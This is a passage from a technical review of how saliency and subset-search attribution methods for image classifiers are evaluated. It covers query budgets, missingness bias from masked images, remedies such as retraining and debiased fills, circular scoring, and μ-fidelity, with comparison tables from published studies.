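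Gu and colleagues estimate that if 0.5 per cent of subsets reach 80 per cent of the best value, 160 random draws would have a 55 per cent chance of finding one, and TRACE would have an 88 per cent chance. For TRACE, they assume that each round multiplies the odds of a good draw by 1.5, but they did not measure that factor.

The table shows what initialization does to complete orderings of 64 regions on correctly classified photographs.

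| Search | CLIP RN101: insertion | Deletion | Queries | ResNet-101: insertion | Deletion | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.6677 | 0.0462 | 4,080 | 0.8407 | 0.1301 | 4,080 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.7038 | 0.0746 | 3,390 | 0.8394 | 0.1451 | 3,650 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.6852 | 0.0718 | 3,580 | 0.8478 | 0.1420 | 3,730 |
| PhaseWin | 0.5691 | 0.0500 | 1,790 | 0.8043 | 0.1483 | 1,750 |
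| CoPAIR, then PhaseWin | 0.6688 | 0.0783 | 1,670 | 0.8145 | 0.1630 | 1,490 |
| TRACE, then PhaseWin | 0.6376 | 0.0750 | 1,760 | 0.8214 | 0.1581 | 1,520 |

Initialization reduces the number of queries in greedy search by only 9 to 17 per cent, because the search still has to do most of the ordering. PhaseWin benefits more. On CLIP RN101, starting PhaseWin from CoPAIR raises its insertion score to that of plain greedy search, with 41 per cent as many queries.

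Deletion scores get worse in every row of the table that uses initialization. On CLIP RN101, starting greedy search from TRACE raises insertion by 0.0175 but worsens deletion by 0.0256. With initialization, insertion minus deletion improves in only one of four comparisons for greedy search, but in three of four for PhaseWin. Deletion probably gets worse because the initializers ignore the removal half of the objective. Giving G more weight in an ordinary greedy search might produce a similar trade-off, and would be a useful control.

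The gain in insertion depends on which eight regions the search starts with, not just on starting with eight. On the same 100 photographs, with CLIP ViT-L/14 as the classifier, greedy search alone had an insertion score of 0.8386. Starting it from random subsets of eight regions lowered the score to between 0.8248 and 0.8268, while CoPAIR raised it to 0.8652.

TRACE saves far more queries when the user wants only a compact subset, because it can stop after about 165. Gu and colleagues tested such subsets on two vision-language models that had wrongly answered whether an object was in a picture. Showing the models only the ten regions that TRACE selected corrected 94.4 and 96.0 per cent of their answers. Greedy orderings corrected about 99 per cent for both models, but they needed more than 4,000 queries and counted as successful if any of their prefixes corrected the answer.

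The user has to choose the subset size in advance, and different sizes can give different regions. When Gu and colleagues compared subsets of eight and four regions, the top four regions of the larger subset included, on average, only 43 per cent of the regions in the smaller one. The best subsets of different sizes may differ, or the random search may find different good answers each time. Repeating the search at one size with new random numbers would help to distinguish these explanations.

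### Ratios and waiting time

Gu and colleagues also compare methods by dividing the insertion score by the number of queries and multiplying by 10,000. For CLIP ViT-L/14, this gives 4.7 for greedy search and 9.2 for PhaseWin. A method that uses few queries can get a high ratio even when its orderings are poor. For example, a random ordering takes no queries, so its ratio is infinite.

In Gu and colleagues' results for photographs that CLIP RN101 misclassified, with the predicted class as the target, the white-box method IGOS++ has by far the highest ratio, 31.2, but the lowest insertion score, 0.1530. PhaseWin scores 0.4264 and has a ratio of 4.2. The count of 49 queries for IGOS++ also leaves out its backward passes. Gu and colleagues warn that the ratio is meaningful only among methods with high scores. Even among those methods, it is more informative to compare scores at the same number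 of queries, or to report how many extra queries an improvement requires. On CLIP ViT-L/14, greedy search has an insertion score 0.0249 higher than PhaseWin's but uses 864 more queries.

Waiting time depends on how many queries can run together. All the candidates in one greedy step are independent, as are all the masks in RISE or HSIC. On hardware that processes 128 images at once, the methods need roughly the following numbers of batches:

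| Method | Queries | Batches |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE, eight regions including their order | up to 196 | 13 |
| HSIC | 1,536 | 12 |
| RISE | 5,000 | 40 |
| Greedy search, 50 regions | 2,550 | 50 |

PhaseWin does not fit neatly into this table because it can run each scan as one batch, but inside the window it often has to accept or reject one region before testing the next. Ordering 50 regions may therefore take about as many rounds as greedy search, although the rounds are much smaller. If small batches take almost as long as large ones, PhaseWin may save little time despite halving the queries. If the provider charges for each query, or the model is so large that it handles one image at a time, the number of queries matters more than the number of rounds.

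In the vision-language experiments, TRACE took 15.8 seconds to select a subset on one model, or about a tenth of a second per query. At that rate, a complete greedy ordering, which needs 4,092 queries, would take about six and a half minutes.

### Choosing a method for a given budget

At two queries per candidate, greedy search can order a number of regions roughly equal to the square root of the query budget. The natural alternative to a faster search is therefore to divide the image into fewer, larger regions.

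| Budget in queries | Regions that greedy search can order | Alternative at a similar cost |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 12 | A TRACE subset of 8 to 10 out of 64 regions |
| 900 | 29 | PhaseWin over about 41 regions, or the first 10 of 50 by greedy search |
| 1,750 | 41 | PhaseWin over 64 regions, started from CoPAIR or TRACE |
| 4,100 | 63 | Greedy search over 64 regions, started from CoPAIR or TRACE |

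For correctly classified photographs, plain greedy search over fewer regions is a sensible default. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of superpixels from 49 to 100, the insertion score barely changed, and on two of the three detection datasets, greedy search over 50 regions beat PhaseWin over 100. PhaseWin makes more sense when the evidence is so small that the image must be divided finely, or when an audit involves thousands of photographs and covering more of them matters more than avoiding an occasional large loss.

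The choice is harder for a misclassified photograph when the target is the true class, because finer regions help most in this case but PhaseWin also falls furthest behind greedy search. If the budget allows only one photograph to be examined closely, full greedy search is safer.

Random masks can still require fewer queries when explaining several classes of one photograph, because the same queries can be used for every class. For five classes, HSIC needs 1,536 queries in total, while greedy search over 41 regions needs about 8,610.

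## When masked images are unfamiliar to the classifier

Using a larger query budget to test more altered images doesn't help if the classifier reacts to the alteration itself. Classifiers learn from complete photographs, so a half-black image is unlike almost anything in their training data. If the target class's score falls after a region is masked, the region may have contained evidence for that class, or the unfamiliar image may have caused the drop. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) warns that this mismatch between training and testing can make comparisons of explanation methods misleading.

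In the toy photograph, blacking out the lake lowers the response from 0.90 to 0.80. The drop has two possible sources:

observed drop = effect of losing the water + effect of adding a black area

A query returns only the sum of the water's effect and the black area's effect. If the black area accounts for the whole 0.10, the water contributes nothing to the classifier's response to the full photograph.

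Some effects of this unfamiliarity do not change the ranking of orderings. Suppose all regions have the same area, and masking lowers the response by an amount that depends only on how many regions are missing. The response then falls by the same amount at each step for every ordering, so the insertion scores all shift equally, as do the deletion scores. The ranking becomes unreliable when the effect depends on which regions are missing, or when it is so strong that the response is near zero whatever remains visible.

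A mask can also add evidence. For example, a constant fill can leave a bird-shaped hole that the classifier still recognises as a bird. The deletion score then gets worse because the regions fit the bird closely. An ordering that removed a rough rectangle around the bird would reveal less of its shape and might score better.

### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how classifiers react to missing parts of an image. They removed squares of 16 × 16 pixels from ImageNet photographs in random order, from most to least salient, and from least to most salient. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a small vision transformer. A convolutional network slides its filters over a complete grid of pixels, so they filled the gaps with black. A vision transformer turns each square into a token, a list of numbers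 that also encodes the square's position, and can process any number of tokens. For ViT-S, they dropped the missing squares' tokens and needed no fill.

With parts of a flatworm photograph missing, ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", while ViT-S predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug". With half of each image removed at random, ResNet-50's predictions across the dataset shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions also changed quickly when the least salient squares were removed first, so lost evidence is unlikely to be the main cause. Once a quarter of the image was missing, its predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph. ViT-S's predictions stayed the same far more often, and when they changed, it was usually to a related class.

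Filling the masked regions with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave results close to those for black. Blurring reduced the bias but did not remove it. Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise photographs they had blurred all over, so some of the improvement may come from information the blur preserved.

Masking larger pieces reduces the bias only a little. Jain and colleagues found the bias in ResNet-50 with superpixels and with squares of every size they tried, although it was weaker for very large squares. The sizes included 32 × 32, which divides a 224 × 224 image into 49 regions, the default number in the 2025 *Less is More*.

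To test the effect on explanations, they ran LIME with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked squares for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed little more than random ones would. They then removed the squares ranked highest by each of four explanations: the network's own, one from a network with the same architecture but a different random start, one from the other architecture, and a random one. ResNet-50 changed its predictions at about the same rate for all four, so the test could not distinguish its own explanation from a random choice. ViT-S was affected most by its own explanation, then by the one from the network with the same architecture.

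The removal test is the stronger evidence in favour of the transformer. The transformer's explanations were bound to agree perfectly across colours, because dropping tokens uses no colour, so their agreement doesn't show whether they are right.

Dropping tokens requires more than black-box access. But even when both models received blacked-out images, ViT-S resisted the bias better than ResNet-50, though not as well as when its tokens were dropped. Earlier results for CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer, may therefore be less affected than those for ResNet-101, a convolutional network. This is an extrapolation, because Jain and colleagues tested neither model.

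A classifier's response to a half-black image still shows how it behaves on such images, which is useful to know if a camera may be partly blocked in use. The objection is to treating that response as a measure of how much evidence the visible regions contain.

### Rankings that depend on the test

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined faithfulness tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. They scored four kinds of saliency map, plus an edge detector that does not use the network, on all 10,000 test images. To score each map, they removed up to 100 of the image's 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and filled the gaps with the dataset's mean colour or with random colours.

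Which method did best depended on the colour used to fill in the removed pixels. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the map that multiplies the gradient by the image did best with the mean colour, and a version of SHAP did best with random colours. Removing the least relevant pixels first changed the ranking even more, placing the edge detector among the two best methods.

Removing the least relevant pixels first produces the same images, in reverse order, as inserting the most relevant pixels first. This result therefore also applies to insertion, but 100 pixels cover only the last tenth of the insertion curve.

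The study also used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently the methods ranked from image to image. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same on every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, from replacing the 100 most relevant pixels with the mean colour. Using random colours instead lowered it to 0.22.

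When alpha is low, the average ranking is a poor guide to which map to trust for a single photograph. The test may still be sound, because one method may suit some photographs better than others. Tomsett and colleagues also found causes of disagreement other than unfamiliar images. For example, replacing every pixel along an edge with the mean colour leaves a visible edge, so some of the evidence survives removal. They tested one small network and conclude that such tests can be unreliable, not that they always are.

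Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, compared deletion and insertion directly on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They tested six gradient-based methods on three versions of ResNet-18: one with standard training, one trained on noisy images and one that also tracks uncertainty. They changed 5 per cent of the pixels at a time, up to 45 per cent, and measured the classifier's accuracy. For the standard network, the rankings were almost opposite:

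| Rank | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
| 2 | SmoothGrad | Plain gradient |
| 3 | Gradient times image | SmoothGrad |
| 4 | Guided backpropagation | Guided backpropagation |
| 5 | Plain gradient | Gradient times image |
| 6 | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |

The rank correlation between these columns is −0.83, and for the other two networks it is −0.89 and −0.71. Grad-CAM was the only method that did worse than a random order on deletion and the only one that did better than random on insertion. According to Nielsen and colleagues, a 2022 study by Nourelahi and colleagues found the same kind of reversal.

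Nielsen and colleagues attribute the results in the table to the error introduced by replacing pixels. This is plausible, but two other explanations also fit. First, necessity and sufficiency can disagree even without any artefact, as they do for the toy ordering A, C, B. Second, the methods differ in how they spread importance. Gradient maps often pick out scattered pixels. Removing these pixels disrupts an object quickly, but the classifier cannot recognise the object from them alone.

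*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds random noise to a comparison of saliency maps and attributes the fall in the response both to the information in the removed pixels and to the isolation of the remaining ones. Removing single pixels in random order quickly isolates the rest, so a random order can be a misleadingly strong baseline. This advantage should shrink when whole regions are removed, because every ordering then removes compact pieces. The two scores can also agree. In Gu and colleagues' comparison on CLIP, the gradient map, HSIC and greedy search rank in the same order on both.

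Integrated Gradients scores pixels by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), removing the method's top-ranked pixels at first lowered the output faster than removing those ranked highest by any other method tested, but the curve then levelled off, even with an inpainted fill. The paper links this to adversarial examples, which are small changes that mislead a network without removing what a person would call evidence.

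Nielsen and colleagues propose a test that avoids removal by repeatedly adding a tenth of the saliency map to the image while tracking accuracy. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad do best on this test. But a gradient is by definition the direction in which a small change affects the output most, so the test inherently favours gradient maps. It also needs a value for every pixel, and can't be used to score an ordering of regions.

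### Retraining on masked images

If masked images are a problem because the classifier has never seen any, one remedy is to train it on them. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2019 under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain". As Tomsett and colleagues describe it, the procedure is:

1. Make a saliency map for every training image.
2. Erase the most relevant pixels of each image.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture and starting weights on the erased images.
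4. Measure how much less accurate it is than the original.

A large loss of accuracy suggests that the maps found the important pixels. Retraining is slow, however. Jain and colleagues needed about 20 hours on four graphics processors to train one ResNet-50, so comparing five methods at five levels of erasure would take about 500 hours. For search methods, the first step is also slow. At roughly 1,740 queries per image, ordering the regions of ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs takes about 2.1 billion queries, or 24 days at a thousand per second. ROAR also evaluates a method over a whole dataset, so it cannot score the explanation of one photograph.

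The more serious objection is that the new network is a different model. Suppose a classifier recognises birds mostly by the lakes around them, and a saliency map correctly ranks the lakes first. ROAR erases the lakes, the new network learns to recognise the birds themselves, and accuracy hardly changes. The map looks poor, although it correctly identified what the original classifier used. Retraining measures whether the erased pixels contain information that nothing else in the image supplies, rather than whether the original network used them.

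Retraining on masked images can also make leakage through the mask worse, because if the images labelled "bird" have bird-shaped holes, the network can learn to predict the label from the shape of the hole.

Jain and colleagues avoided part of this problem by removing a random half of the squares during training, so the masks did not depend on any explanation and could not reveal the class. The retrained ResNet-50 changed its predictions much less when parts were missing, and its own LIME explanation clearly beat the alternatives in the removal test. Retraining made little difference to the transformer. The explanations still describe a new network rather than the original, but this objection does not apply if a developer trains with random masks before release and deploys that network.

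### Changing the fill instead of the network

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) keeps the original network and changes how the masked pixels are filled. Its method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), uses noisy linear imputation, which estimates the missing pixels from their surroundings with a linear rule and adds noise. Compared with filling in a constant colour, this should make the mask's outline less distinct and the image closer to an ordinary photograph.

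The paper compared rankings of attribution methods with and without retraining, using this fill in both cases. The rank correlation was 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. Retraining therefore changes the rankings little when the fill is good, and ROAD needs neither training nor extra queries. However, the benchmark rankings come from retrained networks. The close agreement makes unfamiliarity a less likely source of the rankings, but does not show that they are right about the original network. A linear rule also has fewer known pixels nearby to use inside a large region than at a single missing pixel, so the result may not carry over fully to an image cut into 50 pieces.

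*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) separates the removal test from the choice of fill. This is useful for search methods, which usually find an ordering and score it with the same fill. A search with black fill looks for the order that scores best on black, so its result may depend on quirks in how the classifier reacts to black. Scoring the finished ordering with a different fill tests for this dependence. For 50 regions, the test takes 100 queries per fill, compared with 2,550 for the search.

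Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score also makes fills easier to compare. When the areas are computed with the trapezoid rule, a random ordering has an expected difference of zero under any fill. The subtraction also cancels any effect of masking that depends only on how many equal-sized regions are missing, because that effect contributes equally to both areas. It does not cancel effects that depend on which regions are missing, such as the effect of the bird-shaped hole.

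### Weighting responses by familiarity

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, leave the images alone and discount the responses that seem untrustworthy. They train a second network on the classifier's training data and measure how closely the features of an image match those of the best-matching class. If m is this similarity, the inlier score of a masked image is

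s = [m(masked) − m(grey)] / [m(original) − m(grey)]

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The original photograph scores 1 and a completely grey image scores 0. Their Deletion+ multiplies each response on the deletion curve by s before taking the area. Training the second network on four graphics processors took about 68 minutes for Pascal VOC, a dataset with 20 classes, and 144 hours for ImageNet.

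They also apply the inlier score inside RISE and call the result RISE+. On ImageNet, RISE+ was slightly better by both measures. On VOC, the measures disagreed about which method was better (lower is better throughout):

| Classifier | Deletion, RISE | Deletion, RISE+ | Deletion+, RISE | Deletion+, RISE+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.120 | 0.083 |
| VGG16 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.072 | 0.059 |

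RISE+ and Deletion+ use the same inlier score, so the last two columns are weak evidence that RISE+ is more faithful.

Deletion+ also has a design flaw. A lower area counts as better, and unfamiliar images have low inlier scores, so an ordering can improve its result by producing strange images early. Suppose that removing half of the bird leaves a response of 0.40 on an image with an inlier score of 0.9, and removing the lake leaves 0.80 on an image with a score of 0.3. The products are 0.36 and 0.24, so removing the lake first would give the better Deletion+ result, although it barely lowered the response. The weighting makes more sense for insertion, where it would discount a high response to an unfamiliar image. The similarity is also the highest over all classes, so a masked image that closely resembles a crossword could count as familiar. Jain and colleagues observed ResNet-50 mistaking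 masked images for crosswords.

### Removing one part at a time

Another remedy is to remove very little of the image, because an image becomes less familiar to the classifier as more of it is missing. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), by Hesse and colleagues, introduces the in-domain single-deletion score. This method first fine-tunes the classifier so that images with one missing part are no longer new to it, then removes one part at a time from an otherwise complete image. The score also allows comparisons between different classifiers, and the paper lists the lack of such comparisons as a weakness of existing tests.

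Hesse and colleagues used it to rank 23 attribution methods. Models designed to be explainable did much better than standard ones, and Integrated Gradients could outperform both methods related to Grad-CAM and methods that alter the input. The signs of the importance values also mattered more than earlier work had assumed.

Fine-tuning takes less computation than training from scratch and should change the network less, but the score still applies to an altered network. Single deletions also can't detect redundant evidence. In the earlier photograph, either of the two birds alone gives a response of 0.90 and the lake alone gives none, so removing any one region leaves the response at 0.90. All three regions then seem equally unimportant, but a complete deletion curve shows that the high response requires at least one bird.

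### Putting familiarity into the search

A search can also be designed to avoid unfamiliar images while it builds the ordering. Chen and colleagues included an evidential confidence term in their 2024 objective for this purpose, but it required a second network.

Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, presented at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2026, replace that term and keep the other three. Their version works as follows:

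1. Add random noise to the classifier's weights, with more noise for images whose features are far from the training average.
2. Measure how sensitive the output is to the activations in each layer, using gradients.
3. Repeat several times and average the results into one list of sensitivities per image.
4. Compute how far this list is from the lists for training images.
5. Rescale the distances within the batch to run from 0 to 1, and subtract them from 1 to get the confidence.

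This needs no second network, but it needs the weights, gradients and training data, so it is not a black-box method. The last step also makes confidence relative to the batch, so the most typical image always gets 1 and the least typical always gets 0. If every candidate shows a single region on black, one of them still gets full confidence, however strange it looks. The theorem about greedy search requires the objective to be a fixed function of the subset, but here the same subset could get different values in different batches.

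They tested a bird classifier on its usual photographs and on three kinds of unusual ones. The table shows the results with SLICO superpixels for the existing search and for theirs.

| Photographs | Insertion, existing | Insertion, new | Deletion, existing | Deletion, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds, as in training | 0.7251 | 0.7374 | 0.0272 | 0.0266 |
| North American birds | 0.5232 | 0.5558 | 0.0170 | 0.0163 |
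| CIFAR-100 objects, no animals | 0.3109 | 0.3493 | 0.0256 | 0.0256 |
| CUB birds, distorted | 0.3682 | 0.3801 | 0.0176 | 0.0173 |

Insertion scores improved in every row, by 2 to 12 per cent. With another kind of superpixel, the insertion score for the ordinary CUB birds improved more, but their deletion score worsened from 0.0241 to 0.0290.

A less confident classifier lowers both insertion and deletion scores, even if the regions are ordered equally well. Gupta and colleagues therefore cannot conclude from lower insertion scores alone that existing methods break down on unusual photographs. Deletion scores, for which lower is better, are also lower on those photographs. Dividing each curve by the classifier's response to the full photograph would help to separate the effect of low confidence from that of poor ordering. The CIFAR-100 row is also hard to interpret because a bird classifier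 has no correct answer for a sweet pepper, so a high insertion score means only that a few regions are enough to restore its wrong answer.

For the object detector Grounding DINO, the new term looks less useful. On ordinary COCO photographs with SLICO, insertion rose from 0.3512 to 0.3729, but deletion worsened from 0.0725 to 0.1256. Across the eight combinations of superpixel type and photograph set, insertion minus deletion clearly improved only in the two with distorted COCO images, fell in five, and barely changed in one.

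These experiments concern photographs that are unfamiliar to the classifier even before masking, so they don't address the objection that masking itself makes images unfamiliar. Gupta and colleagues score their orderings with ordinary insertion and deletion curves, so any bias from the masks also affects their results.

### What to do when the fill changes the ranking

The fault usually shows up as a ranking that depends on the fill. Suppose the toy photograph gets a blurred fill, the blurred lake still provides all the evidence that the sharp one did, and the blurred bird provides none. Hiding the lake then changes nothing, and the scores become:

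| Ordering | Insertion, black | Deletion, black | Insertion, blur | Deletion, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.600 | 0.233 | 0.733 | 0.333 |
| A, C, B | 0.467 | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.367 |
| C, A, B | 0.533 | 0.300 | 0.533 | 0.533 |

The ranking A, C, B gets the best deletion score with black fill, while A, B, C gets the best score with blur. Neither fill is wrong. The rankings differ because the classifier responds to a broad area of blue, which black removes and blur preserves. A change of ranking can therefore reveal something about the classifier as well as a fault in the test, so it is worth finding out which regions cause it.

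The probabilities of the other classes help show whether the classifier is responding to the remaining evidence or to the mask itself, and they need no extra queries if the interface returns them all. If hiding the lake moves probability from "bird" to "boat", the classifier may be weighing the remaining evidence differently. If the probability moves to "maze" or "crossword puzzle", as it did for ResNet-50, the classifier is probably responding to the mask. Another warning sign is that the response falls as fast for random orderings of the same regions as for the ordering under test.

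Anyone comparing two methods should score both with at least two dissimilar fills, such as a constant colour and one estimated from the surroundings. For a convolutional network, fewer and larger regions may also help. Anyone with access to a transformer's internals can drop tokens, and a developer can include randomly masked images in a classifier's training before releasing it. If the two methods' ranking still reverses when only the fill changes, the scores are not evidence that either is more faithful on that classifier.

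## When a method is judged by the score it maximises

Scoring with a second fill is an especially useful check on a search method, because greedy search and its test usually share the same fill, the same regions and almost the same formula. The average of the two-sided objective F over the prefixes tracks insertion minus deletion, so greedy search optimises for a good test result at every step.

The test repeats queries that the search has already made. To fill position t, the search queries one image that shows only the first t regions and another that hides them. Those two responses are also the points at step t on the insertion and deletion curves. Scoring a greedy ordering of 50 regions takes no new queries because the search has already recorded all 100 responses. A method based on random masks has queried almost none of these images before the test.

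Before scoring rival methods, Gu and colleagues also aggregate each pixel map into one value per superpixel, which can discard some of the map's information. Suppose a map assigns 1 to the toy bird's markings, which cover a tenth of each half of the bird, and 0 to the rest of the bird. Both halves then average 0.10. If the map assigns 0.15 to the whole lake, the ordering becomes C, A, B, with an insertion score of 0.533. Sorting the regions by their highest value instead gives A, B, C and a score of 0.600. Aggregation can also help a rival method, because inserting scattered pixels starts the insertion curve poorly and inserting whole superpixels may do better.

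### When maximising the score is legitimate

The circularity is harmless if the score measures exactly what the reader wants to know. Gu and colleagues define the goal of attribution as an ordering of image regions in which the first regions quickly recover the model's response when inserted and lower it when removed. Under that definition, a method that finds a better-scoring ordering is better at attribution.

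The search cannot overfit in the usual sense either, as long as we are asking about one photograph, one division into regions and one fill. A classifier often does worse on new photographs than on its training photographs, but repeating a query returns the same score, so two regions that scored 0.80 on a black background during the search will score 0.80 again.

The defence supports little beyond that statement. It doesn't apply to a different fill, or to a different division of the image, which would change the masks' outlines. It also doesn't show that the rival maps are wrong, since a map of average effects over many contexts measures something different. Nor does it show that the classifier relies on those two regions when the whole photograph is visible.

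Yoshikawa and Iwata optimise the classifier itself, fine-tuning it so that explanations of it get better insertion and deletion scores. The scores depend on a hard cut between the top-ranked pixels and the rest, which has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth transition. They also add two penalties to the usual training loss, one for low responses as important pixels appear and one for high responses as those pixels disappear. Explainers such as LIME and Grad-CAM score better on the fine-tuned networks, and accuracy stays high. This may be a good way to build a classifier that is easier to explain, but the higher scores are for a new classifier and don't show that LIME explains the original one any better.

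### A measure that the search does not maximise

μ-fidelity, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura introduced in 2020, tests importance values on random subsets instead of on prefixes:

1. Draw many random subsets S of a fixed size.
2. Add up the importance values of the regions in each subset.
3. Hide each subset in the photograph and record the drop, G(V) − G(V without S).
4. Compute the correlation between the sums and the drops.

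A high correlation means that the map predicts how much the response falls. Gu and colleagues report μ-fidelity for correctly classified photographs and two versions of CLIP:

| Method | ViT-L/14: insertion | ViT-L/14: μ-fidelity | RN101: insertion | RN101: μ-fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.4404 | 0.1881 | 0.3495 | 0.2076 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.4213 | 0.1887 | 0.3540 | 0.2054 |
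| IGOS++ | 0.5224 | 0.1792 | 0.2871 | 0.2219 |
| RISE | 0.6364 | 0.1509 | 0.4627 | 0.1733 |
| HSIC | 0.6755 | 0.1600 | 0.4405 | 0.1835 |
| Greedy search | 0.8239 | 0.1743 | 0.6525 | 0.2101 |
| PhaseWin | 0.7990 | 0.1717 | 0.5981 | 0.2046 |

On ViT-L/14, greedy search beats the plain gradient by 0.38 on insertion but trails it on μ-fidelity. Integrated Gradients has the worst insertion score in the table and the best μ-fidelity. On RN101, greedy search is slightly ahead of both methods on μ-fidelity, but IGOS++ has the best μ-fidelity and the lowest insertion score. Across the seven methods, the rank correlation between insertion and μ-fidelity is −0.64 on ViT-L/14 and −0.36 on RN101. Gu and colleagues say that greedy search has the best faithfulness overall, which fits their other three measures but not μ-fidelity.

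These results don't show that the gradient maps are more faithful. All the correlations are weak, since a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in the drops. μ-fidelity is also biased towards some kinds of explanation.

A correlation-based measure needs importance values, but a search produces only an order. Visual Precision Search derives values from changes in F, and its rule gives the toy regions A, B and C values of 1, 0.33 and 0. Hiding the regions one at a time lowers the response by 0.50, 0.50 and 0.10, and the correlation between these drops and the values is 0.76. A map that gives equal values to A and B, the two halves of the bird, has a correlation of 1, although both maps rank C, the lake, last.

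The size of the subsets matters even more. Hiding both halves of the bird lowers the response by 0.60, because the lake still gives 0.30, while hiding the lake and either half lowers it by 0.80. Any map that gives the halves equal values and the lake a lower one therefore has a correlation of −1 for pairs, the worst possible result, although it gets the best possible result for single regions. Gu and colleagues don't state the subset size they used.

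Small subsets may favour gradient maps, because most of the photograph stays visible and a gradient describes the effect of small changes. Larger random subsets test regions in typical contexts, whereas greedy search mainly aims to choose the first few regions well. But averaging over random masks does not guarantee a good result, since RISE and HSIC have the two lowest values in the table on both classifiers.

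μ-fidelity even has a circular case of its own. LIME with equal weights, and without its selection step, finds the values whose sums best predict the responses to its masks. If the test used those masks, no other set of values could have a higher correlation. Changing the measure can therefore move the circularity from one method to another.

For object detectors, Gu and colleagues also check a map against the box that a person drew around the object. On rare classes from the LVIS dataset, greedy search over 50 regions scored 0.3411 for insertion, compared with 0.2009 for ODAM, a gradient method for detectors. The highest point of the search's map fell inside the box in 99 per cent of cases, compared with 61 per cent for ODAM. However, only 14 per cent of the map's total importance lay inside the box, compared with 21 per cent for ODAM. The box tests measure plausibility, and they aren't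 fully independent of the search, because its objective for detectors includes overlap with the target box.

### An uninformative map with good scores

Some measures are so lenient that a map with no information can do well on them. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, show this with Fake-CAM, a map that equals 1 everywhere except in the top-left pixel, where it is 0. They compared it with Grad-CAM and related methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and six networks. Two of their measures multiply the photograph by the map and query the classifier on the result:

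- Average Drop is the percentage by which the target response falls, with rises counted as zero. Lower is better.
- Average Increase is the percentage of photographs for which the response rises. Higher is better.

Multiplying by Fake-CAM alters a single corner pixel, so the response hardly changes. The table shows the results for VGG-16, with all scores on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Map | Average Drop | Average Increase | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion |
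|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 | 2.83 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 | 8.44 |
| XGrad-CAM | 73.84 | 4.09 | 11.59 | 14.95 | 3.36 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 8.82 | 36.60 | 27.78 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 36.72 | 16.11 | 10.57 | 31.36 | 20.79 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 | 37.48 |

Fake-CAM has the best Average Drop on all six networks. Poppi and colleagues write that it also has the best Average Increase on all six, but in their figures Score-CAM does better on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101.

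Insertion and deletion are harder to game. Fake-CAM has the worst deletion score on all six networks and the worst insertion score on five. The exception is VGG-16, where it beats three real maps on insertion. Nearly all its pixels have the same value, so its curves depend on how the software breaks ties. When deletion is subtracted from insertion, Fake-CAM ranks last on all six networks, with differences between −2.11 and 2.83. The reversal identity predicts a difference near zero, on average, for an ordering without information.

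Poppi and colleagues propose a replacement called ADCC, which combines Average Drop with a penalty for large maps and a test of whether the method produces the same map for the masked photograph. Fake-CAM scores only 0.01 out of 100 on it. But the size penalty is appropriate only if the classifier uses a small part of the image. Of the four real maps on ResNeXt-101, Grad-CAM's has the best ADCC score but the worst insertion and deletion scores.

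### Confident predictions from meaningless pixels

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of Grad-CAM and related methods, notes that a faithful map can reveal that a classifier relies on an unwanted shortcut. An explanation that looks like nonsense may therefore be correct, and it can be hard to tell whether the classifier or the search produced the nonsense.

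Work on sufficient input subsets raises this problem directly. Carter, Mueller, Jain and Gifford introduced the idea in 2019. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the class probability at or above a chosen threshold when fill replaces all the others. The search for one works backwards:

1. Start with the complete image.
2. Test the removal of each remaining pixel, and remove the one whose absence lowers the response least.
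3. Repeat until no pixels remain.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order until the response reaches the threshold.

On the toy photograph, with regions in place of pixels, backward removal takes out the lake first, because the bird alone still gives 0.80. With a threshold of 0.80, it returns the two halves of the bird. Greedy search on G starts with the lake. Backward removal on single pixels needs about 525,000 queries for an image of 1,024 pixels.

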